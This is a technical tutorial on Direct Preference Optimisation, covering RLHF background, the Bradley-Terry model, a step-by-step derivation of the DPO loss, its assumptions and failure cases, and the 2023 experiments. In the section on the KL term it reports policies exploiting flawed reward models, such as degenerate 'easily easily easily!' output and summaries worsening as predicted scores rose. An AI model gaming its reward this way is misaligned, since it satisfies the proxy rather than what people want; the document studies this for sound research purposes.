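# Direct Preference Optimisation: how it works, how to write it from scratch, and how to train it on preference data made by language models

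## What preference tuning is and what came before DPO

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI had used to turn its GPT-3 model into an assistant. Both are forms of preference tuning, which comes late in a model's training. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining) and to answer like an assistant by imitating examples (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert says current recipes combine SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. He credits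 preference tuning mainly with improving style and subtle qualities that are hard to quantify, and with a smaller gain in capability.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example of a preference pair adapted from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human judgements. The prompt is "What is malaria?" The chosen response quotes a health agency's definition of malaria as a serious disease that people catch from a parasite carried by mosquitoes. The rejected response is "I don't know what malaria is."

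Training on this pair should make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The hope is that the same change to the model's parameters carries over to other prompts, so that the model also gives a direct answer to a question about cholera, for example.

A pair records which response the labeller chose, but not why or by how much. In another pair from the same source, on whether garlic helps with colds, the chosen response says that it can help but may make you stink, while the rejected one suggests garlic might be among the best natural antibiotics. The labeller may have preferred the joke, the brevity or the more modest claim. One pair isn't enough to tell which, but many pairs together can be, though a model trained on them may also learn any accidental feature that the chosen responses share.

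### The probability of a whole response

To make a response "more probable", training needs a number for the probability of the response as a whole. A language model supplies probabilities one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the probability of a sequence as the product of these. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃:

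```
π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) · π(t₂ | x, t₁) · π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂)
```

The letter π stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model in training. Suppose the response to the malaria question is just "A parasitic disease", with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given everything before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| parasitic | 0.1 | −2.303 |
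| disease | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| Whole response | 0.04 (product) | −3.219 (sum) |

The last entry is the response log-probability, and almost everything in DPO is arithmetic on log-probabilities like this one. A real response also ends in a stop token, whose probability counts like any other. Logarithms are needed in practice because the probabilities themselves can be too small to store. A response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Its log-probability is about −208, which 32-bit arithmetic can easily represent.

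Logarithms also turn ratios into differences. If training raises the probability of "parasitic" from 0.1 to 0.2, the probability of the whole response doubles, and its log-probability rises by 0.693, the logarithm of 2. Doubling the probability of any response raises its log-probability by the same amount, however improbable the response was at the start.

### Supervised fine-tuning and its limits

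A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which is often different from answering. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with GPT: asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request of the same type, about the theory of gravity. SFT deals with this. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the log-probability of each one by minimising

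```
L_SFT = − log π_θ(y | x)
```

where θ stands for the model's parameters. This is the same next-token objective as in pretraining, applied to better chosen text.

Imitation has weaknesses that more examples would not obviously fix. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the SFT loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also pushes the model towards every example, including the poor ones. SFT only raises the probability of text that somebody wrote as an example answer, and its data does not mark responses such as "I don't know what malaria is" as ones to avoid. Comparisons add that information, and they apply to whole responses, whereas the SFT loss works token by token.

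Preferences are also easier to collect. Writing an excellent answer requires knowledge of the subject, but choosing between two answers requires, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, only an opinion about the result. Many prompts also have no single ideal answer. Lambert contrasts two replies to a person panicking about a presentation the next day. One briskly tells them to practise and stop overthinking, while the other calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests one quick run-through. Neither is wrong, but most people could immediately say which they would rather receive.

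In an early version of their labelling, Ziegler and colleagues asked for a score out of ten instead of a comparison. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted as the model's output changed during training. Comparisons avoid both problems, but they are still noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time when comparing responses.

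### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning such noisy choices into something a model can learn from takes an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

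```
p(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))]
                            = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))
```

Here y_w is the chosen response (the winner) and y_l is the rejected one (the loser). The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

If the definition of malaria scores 2.0 and the disclaimer scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so labellers should choose the definition about 82% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%. Two labellers choosing independently with these odds would agree on about 70% of such pairs, close to the agreement rate among OpenAI's contractors.

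Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only their difference. The scores therefore have no absolute zero, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

This is a strong assumption because it gives each response a single score for everybody. If half the labellers like jokes and half dislike them, the model treats their disagreement as if each labeller had chosen at random. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their data mostly recorded the tastes of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

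### RLHF in three stages

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used RLHF to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise text. Stiennon and colleagues improved the summaries with larger models and more careful labelling. Ouyang and colleagues then extended RLHF to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers typed in. They called the result InstructGPT, and its three training stages became the standard method.

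**Supervised fine-tuning.** OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by its contractors.

**Reward model.** For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the company's models. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model is itself a language model, a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y). Training minimises

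```
L_RM = − log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))
```

averaged over the pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood. With the scores above, the loss on the malaria pair is −log 0.82, or 0.20. Had the labeller chosen the disclaimer, it would be 1.70, and the correction to the scores would be correspondingly larger.

**Reinforcement learning.** The last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and generates a response to each prompt, and the reward model scores the finished text. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, while limiting how much any one batch can change it. PPO also uses another network, the value function, to estimate the final score from an unfinished response. It raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than the value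 function estimated and lowers the probability of the others.

OpenAI's labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to that of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

### The objective and its KL term

The reinforcement learning stage maximises more than the score. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, where D is the set of prompts and E denotes an average, the objective is

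```
max over π_θ:   E[ r(x, y) ]  −  β · KL( π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )
                x from D, y from π_θ
```

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved away from it:

```
KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ],   y from π_θ
```

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the policy moves to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the favoured response scores 1 and the other scores 0, this move raises the objective from 0.5 to about 0.86 when β is 0.1. When β is 2, the divergence is penalised more heavily and the same move lowers the objective to about 0.16, so the policy does better to stay nearer the reference.

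The KL penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a limited range of text. Stiennon and colleagues found that theirs favoured long summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the better version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. A policy optimised strongly enough will exploit flaws like that. They trained policies with a range of KL penalties against an early reward model and had people compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Mild optimisation improved the summaries, but past a point people liked them less even as the predicted score kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

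Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using an automatic classifier to reward cheerful story continuations, and it filled its output with strings such as "easily easily easily!" The penalty also preserves variety, because a policy that puts all its probability on one high-scoring response is far from the reference and so incurs a large penalty.

The KL term cannot correct a wrong reward. In one of their runs, a programming error flipped the sign of the reward, but training still pulled the model towards natural language. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to produce only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

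### Why RLHF was hard to run in early 2023

PPO uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. If each has 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 56 gigabytes. The policy and the value function need further memory for gradients and the optimiser's running averages, because both are trained. The models can differ in size. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for its largest policy, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

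Unlike SFT, which trains on a fixed set of text, PPO also has to sample new responses from the policy throughout training, generating each one token by token before it can be scored. The reinforcement learning stage for Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days.

Tuning the settings was a further burden. Ziegler and colleagues used different learning rates and batch sizes for their style and summarisation tasks, and different values of β (0.1 and 0.03) for two summarisation datasets. Even with β fixed, runs that differed only in their random seed could end at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments they therefore added a controller that adjusted β by up to 2% at each update to keep the KL divergence near a target, which added two more settings. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made their model worse on several public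 benchmarks. They mixed pretraining text back into training to limit the decline, which added another coefficient to tune.

Human comparisons were also expensive. Lambert puts the data budgets at $100,000 to $1 million, which open groups could not afford. AI-written labels already existed, most prominently in Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), where a language model compared responses against written principles. These labels made the data cheaper but did not change the reinforcement learning stage.

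Few groups outside the large companies managed the whole pipeline. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were still struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most models described as "aligned" had only been through SFT.

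## The derivation of the DPO loss

PPO approaches the best policy by trial and error, but researchers had worked out an exact solution to the objective it maximises before DPO. Nobody could compute that solution for a language model, because it contains a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the sum cancels when the solution is substituted into the Bradley-Terry model. The resulting loss requires only the policy, the reference model and a set of preference pairs.

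The derivation has four steps: solve the objective for a given reward, rearrange the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, put that expression into the Bradley-Terry model, and fit the result to data.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt x, and suppose that every possible response y has a known reward r(x, y). Assume also that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, chosen separately for each prompt. Both parts of the RLHF objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one sum:

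```
J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]
```

Any number r equals β log exp(r/β), so the reward can move inside the logarithm:

```
J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ] )
```

This is almost −β times a KL divergence. The trouble is that the quantities in square brackets do not add up to 1, so they are not a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total, which has the name partition function and the symbol Z(x), turns them into one:

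```
Z(x)    = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)
```

The square brackets now equal Z(x) · π*(y|x). Splitting the logarithm of that product gives

```
J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* )
```

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, but not on the policy. The policy can therefore raise the objective only by shrinking the KL divergence. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The proof takes one line, because log z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, with equality only at z = 1:

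```
−KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ_y π log(π*/π)  ≤  Σ_y π · (π*/π − 1)  =  Σ_y π* − Σ_y π  =  0
```

So π* is the single best policy. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 5 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
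|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.568 | 0.784 | 0.919 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.279 | 0.173 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.152 | 0.042 | 0.007 |

For β = 1, the three products are 0.5 × e = 1.359, 0.3 × 1 = 0.300 and 0.2 × e⁻¹ = 0.074. Their total, Z, is 1.733, and dividing each product by Z gives the column for β = 1. The reference model scores 0.30 on the objective. A policy that always answers A scores only 0.31, which is its reward of 1 minus its divergence of log 2, or 0.69. The optimum scores log Z, or 0.55.

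### Why Z(x) is out of reach

With three responses, Z is a sum of three terms. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁰ responses of exactly 20 tokens, and most useful responses are longer than that.

Sampling does not help much in computing Z(x). Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so in principle we can estimate it from a sample of them. But when β is 0.1, raising a response's reward by 1 multiplies its exp(r/β) by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A few rare responses can therefore make up most of the total, and a sample of ordinary size will usually miss them. Rafailov and colleagues say that the estimate takes a lot of computation even with a reward model in hand.

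Knowing Z(x) would also not be enough to generate text from π*, because a language model generates one token at a time and the formula gives probabilities only for whole responses. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the next-token probabilities. They are again the reference model's probabilities times an exponential, but the reward of an unfinished response is an average over every way the text could continue. RLHF therefore still needed reinforcement learning to approximate π*, even though the formula for π* was known.

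### How the partition function cancels

The formula for π* turns a reward into a policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reverse:

```
log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)
```

Z(x) is still there and still unknown. However, it is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards:

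```
r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) )
                    − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )
```

The two β log Z(x) terms have cancelled, so the difference in reward can be computed from the probabilities alone. In the toy case with β = 1, log(0.784/0.5) is 0.450 for response A and log(0.173/0.3) is −0.550 for response B. The difference is 1, which is the true difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people should then prefer A to B with probability σ(1), or about 73%.

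The partition functions cancel only because both responses answer the same prompt. If a labeller compared an answer to a question about malaria with an answer to a question about garlic, the difference in rewards would contain two unrelated partition functions, one for each prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues also use this term, β log Z(x), to explain part of PPO's instability. Subtracting it from the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but without a baseline like it, the gradient can vary greatly from one sample to the next. PPO can train a value function to supply the baseline. In DPO, the baseline is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels.

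### The loss

Everything so far concerns an ideal policy π* and the true reward. The last step puts the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and looks for the parameters that make the labellers' choices most probable. As with the reward model, that means minimising the negative log-likelihood:

```
L_DPO = − log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) )
               − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )
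```

averaged over the preference pairs. This is the reward model's loss from RLHF, except that the score is now the implicit reward

```
r̂(x,y) = β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )
```

and the loss depends on the reward margin, r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l).

Suppose the reference model gives the definition of malaria a log-probability of −45 and the short disclaimer −12. After some training, the policy gives them −43 and −14. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.2, the margin is 0.4, and the predicted chance that a labeller chooses the definition is σ(0.4), or 60%. The loss is 0.51. It began at log 2, or 0.69, as it does for every pair when the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The disclaimer is still far more probable than the definition, mostly because it is shorter, but the loss depends only on how far each log-probability has moved from the reference.

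The loss has a sensible minimum when the labels are as noisy as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If many people compare A with B and 73% choose A, the average loss on that pair is

```
−0.73 · log σ(m) − 0.27 · log σ(−m)
```

where m is the margin. This is lowest at m = 1, the true difference in reward. If only one person labels the pair, the second term is missing and a larger margin always lowers the loss, which is the starting point for a variant called IPO.

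The same derivation works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to a full ranking, and Z(x) cancels there too, though most people use pairs.

### The gradient and its weight

Write m for the reward margin, so that the loss on a pair is −log σ(m). The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the derivative of the loss with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). The reference model stays fixed, so only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of m. Multiplying the two gives

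```
∇L_DPO = −β · σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]
```

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The term in square brackets pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one. This is meant to widen the gap between the two, which can happen even while both probabilities fall.

The σ factor is a weight equal to the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice. At a margin of −2, where the policy ranks the pair wrongly, the weight is 0.88. It is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect.

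The derivation in the appendix to the DPO paper swaps the two rewards inside σ, which would give the largest weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. The main text of the paper has them in the correct order, as does Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

Without the weight, training would increase log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x). This difference has no maximum, because the log-probability of the rejected response can fall without limit. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

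### What β controls

In RLHF, β multiplies a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples. DPO doesn't compute this penalty, so its β acts through the weight in the gradient instead. The margin is β times the change in the log-ratio of the two responses, so with β = 0.1 that log-ratio must increase by 20 before the weight falls to 0.12. With β = 0.5, an increase of 4 is enough. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

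The effect on the final policy is easiest to see in a form given by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*:

```
log( π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) ) = log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) + ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) / β
```

The optimum's log-ratio between two responses is the reference model's log-ratio plus the difference in reward divided by β. Suppose the reference model gives the better of two responses a probability of 0.1, and people prefer that response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in reward of 1. The optimum then gives the better response a probability of 0.23 with β = 1, and more than 0.999 with β = 0.1.

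The shift of 10 in the log-ratio needed for a preference of 73% can come from small changes in each token's probability, because a response may have hundreds of tokens. If the whole shift came from a chosen response of 300 tokens, each token's probability would have to rise by only about 3% on average.

Yang and colleagues conclude from cases like the one with β = 1 that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the optimal policy already makes the preferred response more probable. That seems too strong, because the substitution into Bradley-Terry is valid for any reward and any reference model that gives both responses some probability, and RLHF has the same optimum, as they acknowledge. They also claim that DPO has a different goal because it keeps increasing the margin. This is true when each pair has a single label, but not when the labels are noisy in the way the derivation assumes. Their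 example does show that neither method guarantees a policy that usually gives the preferred answer, since a strong reference model or a large β can outweigh the labels.

Lambert considers β easier to tune in DPO than in reinforcement learning, although the best value still depends on the model and the data.

### In what sense a language model is a reward model

The DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is based on a theorem about which rewards the implicit form can express. The form may seem restrictive because it drops the term β log Z(x).

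Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same Bradley-Terry preferences, so preference data cannot distinguish between them. Choosing a policy doesn't require distinguishing between them, because they also have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies each term π_ref · exp(r/β) and the terms' total Z(x) by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), so their ratio, which is the optimal policy, does not change.

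Theorem 1 of the paper then states that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability. To find it, start from any reward r in the class, compute its optimal policy, and subtract β log Z(x):

| Response | Original reward | Implicit reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.450 |
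| B | 0 | −0.550 |
| C | −1 | −1.550 |

The appendix shows that each class contains only one such reward. If two policies π and π′ gave equivalent implicit rewards, π′ would equal π times exp(f(x)/β). Each policy's probabilities must add up to 1 over all responses, so that factor must be 1 and the policies must be the same.

DPO therefore loses no generality by using the implicit form. Training fits a reward model, and the network itself is the optimal policy for that reward, so no second stage is needed to find it. Anyone with both the trained policy and its reference model can also score new text by comparing their log-probabilities. These scores can rank two answers to the same prompt, but they can't be compared between prompts because the preference data don't determine f(x).

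The theorem guarantees that a suitable probability distribution π exists, but not that a particular neural network can represent it or that training will find it.

### What the derivation assumes

For DPO to end at the same policy as ideal RLHF, the reference model must give every response some probability, there must be enough data, the preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy must be flexible enough to reach the optimum.

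The condition on the reference model, that π_ref(y|x) is above zero, is the easiest to meet because a language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, though it may be tiny. If π_ref(y|x) were zero, the log-ratio would be undefined and no reward could give the response a positive probability.

A bigger problem is that the data may not cover every response. If the preference pairs in the toy case compare A with B many times but never include C, then with β = 1 the loss is lowest whenever A is 4.53 times as probable as B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042 therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.082, 0.018 and 0.900, even though the second policy usually produces C, the worst response. PPO would at least sample C during training, so the reward model and the KL penalty could act on it.

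DPO may also need more pairs than a reward model does. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token responses in which the reward depends on only k of d features. Because the reward is this simple, a reward model's error can shrink roughly in proportion to k log d divided by the number of pairs, while DPO's error is proportional to d divided by the number of pairs. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants. The ideal policy combines the reward with the reference model's behaviour, so a simple reward can still require a complicated policy. In their experiments with a version of GPT-2 on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, the reward model's advantage grew as the number of pairs fell.

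The Bradley-Terry assumption can fail even when people's preferences form a consistent ranking. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each difference in reward is 1. The difference between A and C must then be 2, so people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is also 73%, no set of rewards fits all three percentages. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, DPO's best fit predicts about 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C.

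In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of failure by adding up the log-odds of preference around triangles of responses. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. In the example it is 1 + 1 − 1, or 1. They prove that, under some conditions on how extreme preferences are, the average squared sum limits how low the DPO loss can go, and a larger model does not remove the limit. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss still has a single best solution for general preferences.

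Wills and colleagues also show that a loss close to its minimum guarantees accuracy close to its maximum. Accuracy here is how often the policy, compared with the reference model, has shifted probability towards the response that people prefer. It falls short of its maximum by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. For example, if the loss is within 0.005 of its minimum, accuracy is within 10 percentage points of its maximum. They point out that this does not mean the model generates better text.

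### When the policy is too limited

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot represent every distribution over those responses. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that when the policy cannot represent the optimum, DPO finds the expressible reward closest to the true reward, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

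Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It can raise the first response only by lowering the second, and vice versa. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. People prefer the first, by a difference in reward of 1, and DPO fits that difference. With β = 1, this means θ = 1:

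| | First response (reward 2) | Second response (reward 3) | Third response (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

DPO has made the best response the least likely and left the policy worse than before training, even though the labels were correct, the data were unlimited and the optimisation was perfect. If most of the comparisons had been between the first and second responses, DPO would have moved θ the other way. RLHF avoids the problem here because it averages the reward over the policy's own responses, regardless of which pairs the labellers saw.

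Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, and a penalty keeps them from absorbing anything else. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. We can't tell from this large gain how much of DPO's weakness on real data comes from a limited policy, because the extra numbers also change training in other ways.

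RLHF avoids the bad policy in this example because it is given a perfect reward model. A reward model with the same limitation as the policy could only assign scores of the form α, −α and 0. It would learn 1, −1 and 0 from the same lopsided comparisons, and reinforcement learning would then produce the same bad policy as DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves more generally that, without a reference model and with exact optimisation, the two methods produce the same policy whenever the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards.

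Shi and colleagues, working concurrently with Gopalan and colleagues, reach the same result with a reference model and also cover the unequal cases. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy cannot reach the optimum, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the policy is flexible enough but the reward model is too weak, DPO does better, because RLHF loses information when it reduces the preferences to a poor reward. When both are too weak in different ways, either method can do better.

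They tested these predictions on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, using a version of DPO that collects new pairs during training. RLHF did better when they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and DPO did better when they weakened the reward model by training only its last layers.

It is less certain which case is more common in practice. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy, which looks like the case that favours DPO. But Shi and colleagues argue that, at equal size, the policy is more likely to fall short. A reward model only has to judge a finished response, while the policy has to choose each token accounting for every possible ending.

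## The first experiments, 2023

In theory, DPO and RLHF reach the same policy under certain conditions, but real models are trained with limited data and imperfect optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues therefore compared DPO with the alternatives on three tasks: continuing film reviews, summarising Reddit posts and answering people's questions. Their models had between 774 million and 6 billion parameters.

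### Film reviews

In the simplest task, the model had to continue an IMDb film review in a positive tone, given its first few words. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews, then sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. An existing sentiment classifier scored every continuation. Four continuations form six pairs, so the openings produced 150,000 pairs. The higher-scoring continuation in each pair became the chosen response.

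One of the first datasets used for DPO was already fully synthetic. A language model wrote the responses and a classifier labelled them. The researchers did this to measure how much reward each policy earned, not to save money. When people supply the preferences, nobody knows the true reward, but here it was the classifier's score by definition. The researchers also measured each policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

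Both numbers matter, because a policy can usually earn more by moving further. The toy case from the derivation, with responses A, B and C worth 1, 0 and −1, shows the trade-off:

| Policy | KL divergence from the reference | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.30 |
| Optimum for β = 5 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Optimum for β = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Always A | 0.69 | 1.00 |
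| A 60%, B 40%, C never | 0.22 | 0.60 |

The first five policies lie on the reward-KL frontier, so no policy with the same divergence gets a higher reward. The last policy is below the frontier. It has a larger divergence than the optimum for β = 1 but a lower reward, because part of its divergence comes from making B more likely.

Rafailov and colleagues ran 22 training runs, varying how far each method let the policy move. They tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and target divergences from 3 to 12 for PPO, and measured reward and divergence every 100 steps. DPO earned the most reward for a given divergence, beating both PPO with a learned reward model and a version of PPO that received the classifier's score directly.

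That last result is surprising, since this version of PPO was trained on the true reward. An ideal optimiser with that reward would sit on the frontier, where no other method could beat it. The gap must therefore come from PPO failing to find the best policy, not from a fault in its objective. The researchers had tried to improve its performance by normalising the rewards and tuning the settings beyond a standard library's defaults.

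### Reddit summaries

For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues used the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected on Reddit posts. According to *COPR* (2024), a preference-learning paper that uses the same data, the summaries came from people and from several models with up to 12 billion parameters. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, so most of the pairs contained text from other models.

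The researchers had no true reward to score the summaries with, so they measured a win rate. They gave GPT-4 a post and two summaries in random order, one from the model being tested and one written by a person. They asked it to explain its preference in one sentence and then name the better summary.

The result depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from its probabilities as they are. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%, its best result. The difference was larger at higher temperatures, where PPO could fall to the level of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's win rate fell much less.

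Another baseline, supervised training on the chosen summaries alone, hardly improved on the SFT model. This suggests that DPO's gain came from the contrast with the rejected summaries, not just from training on more good ones.

PPO also trained on Reddit posts without preference labels, which might have helped it summarise unfamiliar text. To test this, the researchers had both policies summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. DPO still did better. At temperature 0, its summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%.

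### How far GPT-4 agreed with people

These win rates are only as reliable as the judge, GPT-4. Rafailov and colleagues tried two prompts for it. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 had to pick the summary that better covered the most important points, and it chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did. The concise prompt therefore added that the summary should leave out unimportant or irrelevant details.

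They checked both prompts against the judgements of 24 volunteers, mostly computer science students at Stanford. Each comparison set a summary from one system against a summary from PPO at temperature 0:

| | DPO, temperature 0.25 | SFT, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
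| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement of simple prompt with people | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement of concise prompt with people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | not measured | 87% |

DPO lost to PPO under the simple prompt but beat it under the concise one. The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to those of the volunteers. That choice was reasonable, but it means the 61% and 57% on Reddit posts depend on a judgement about wording. The volunteers preferred DPO 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points. This supports DPO but leaves the size of its lead uncertain.

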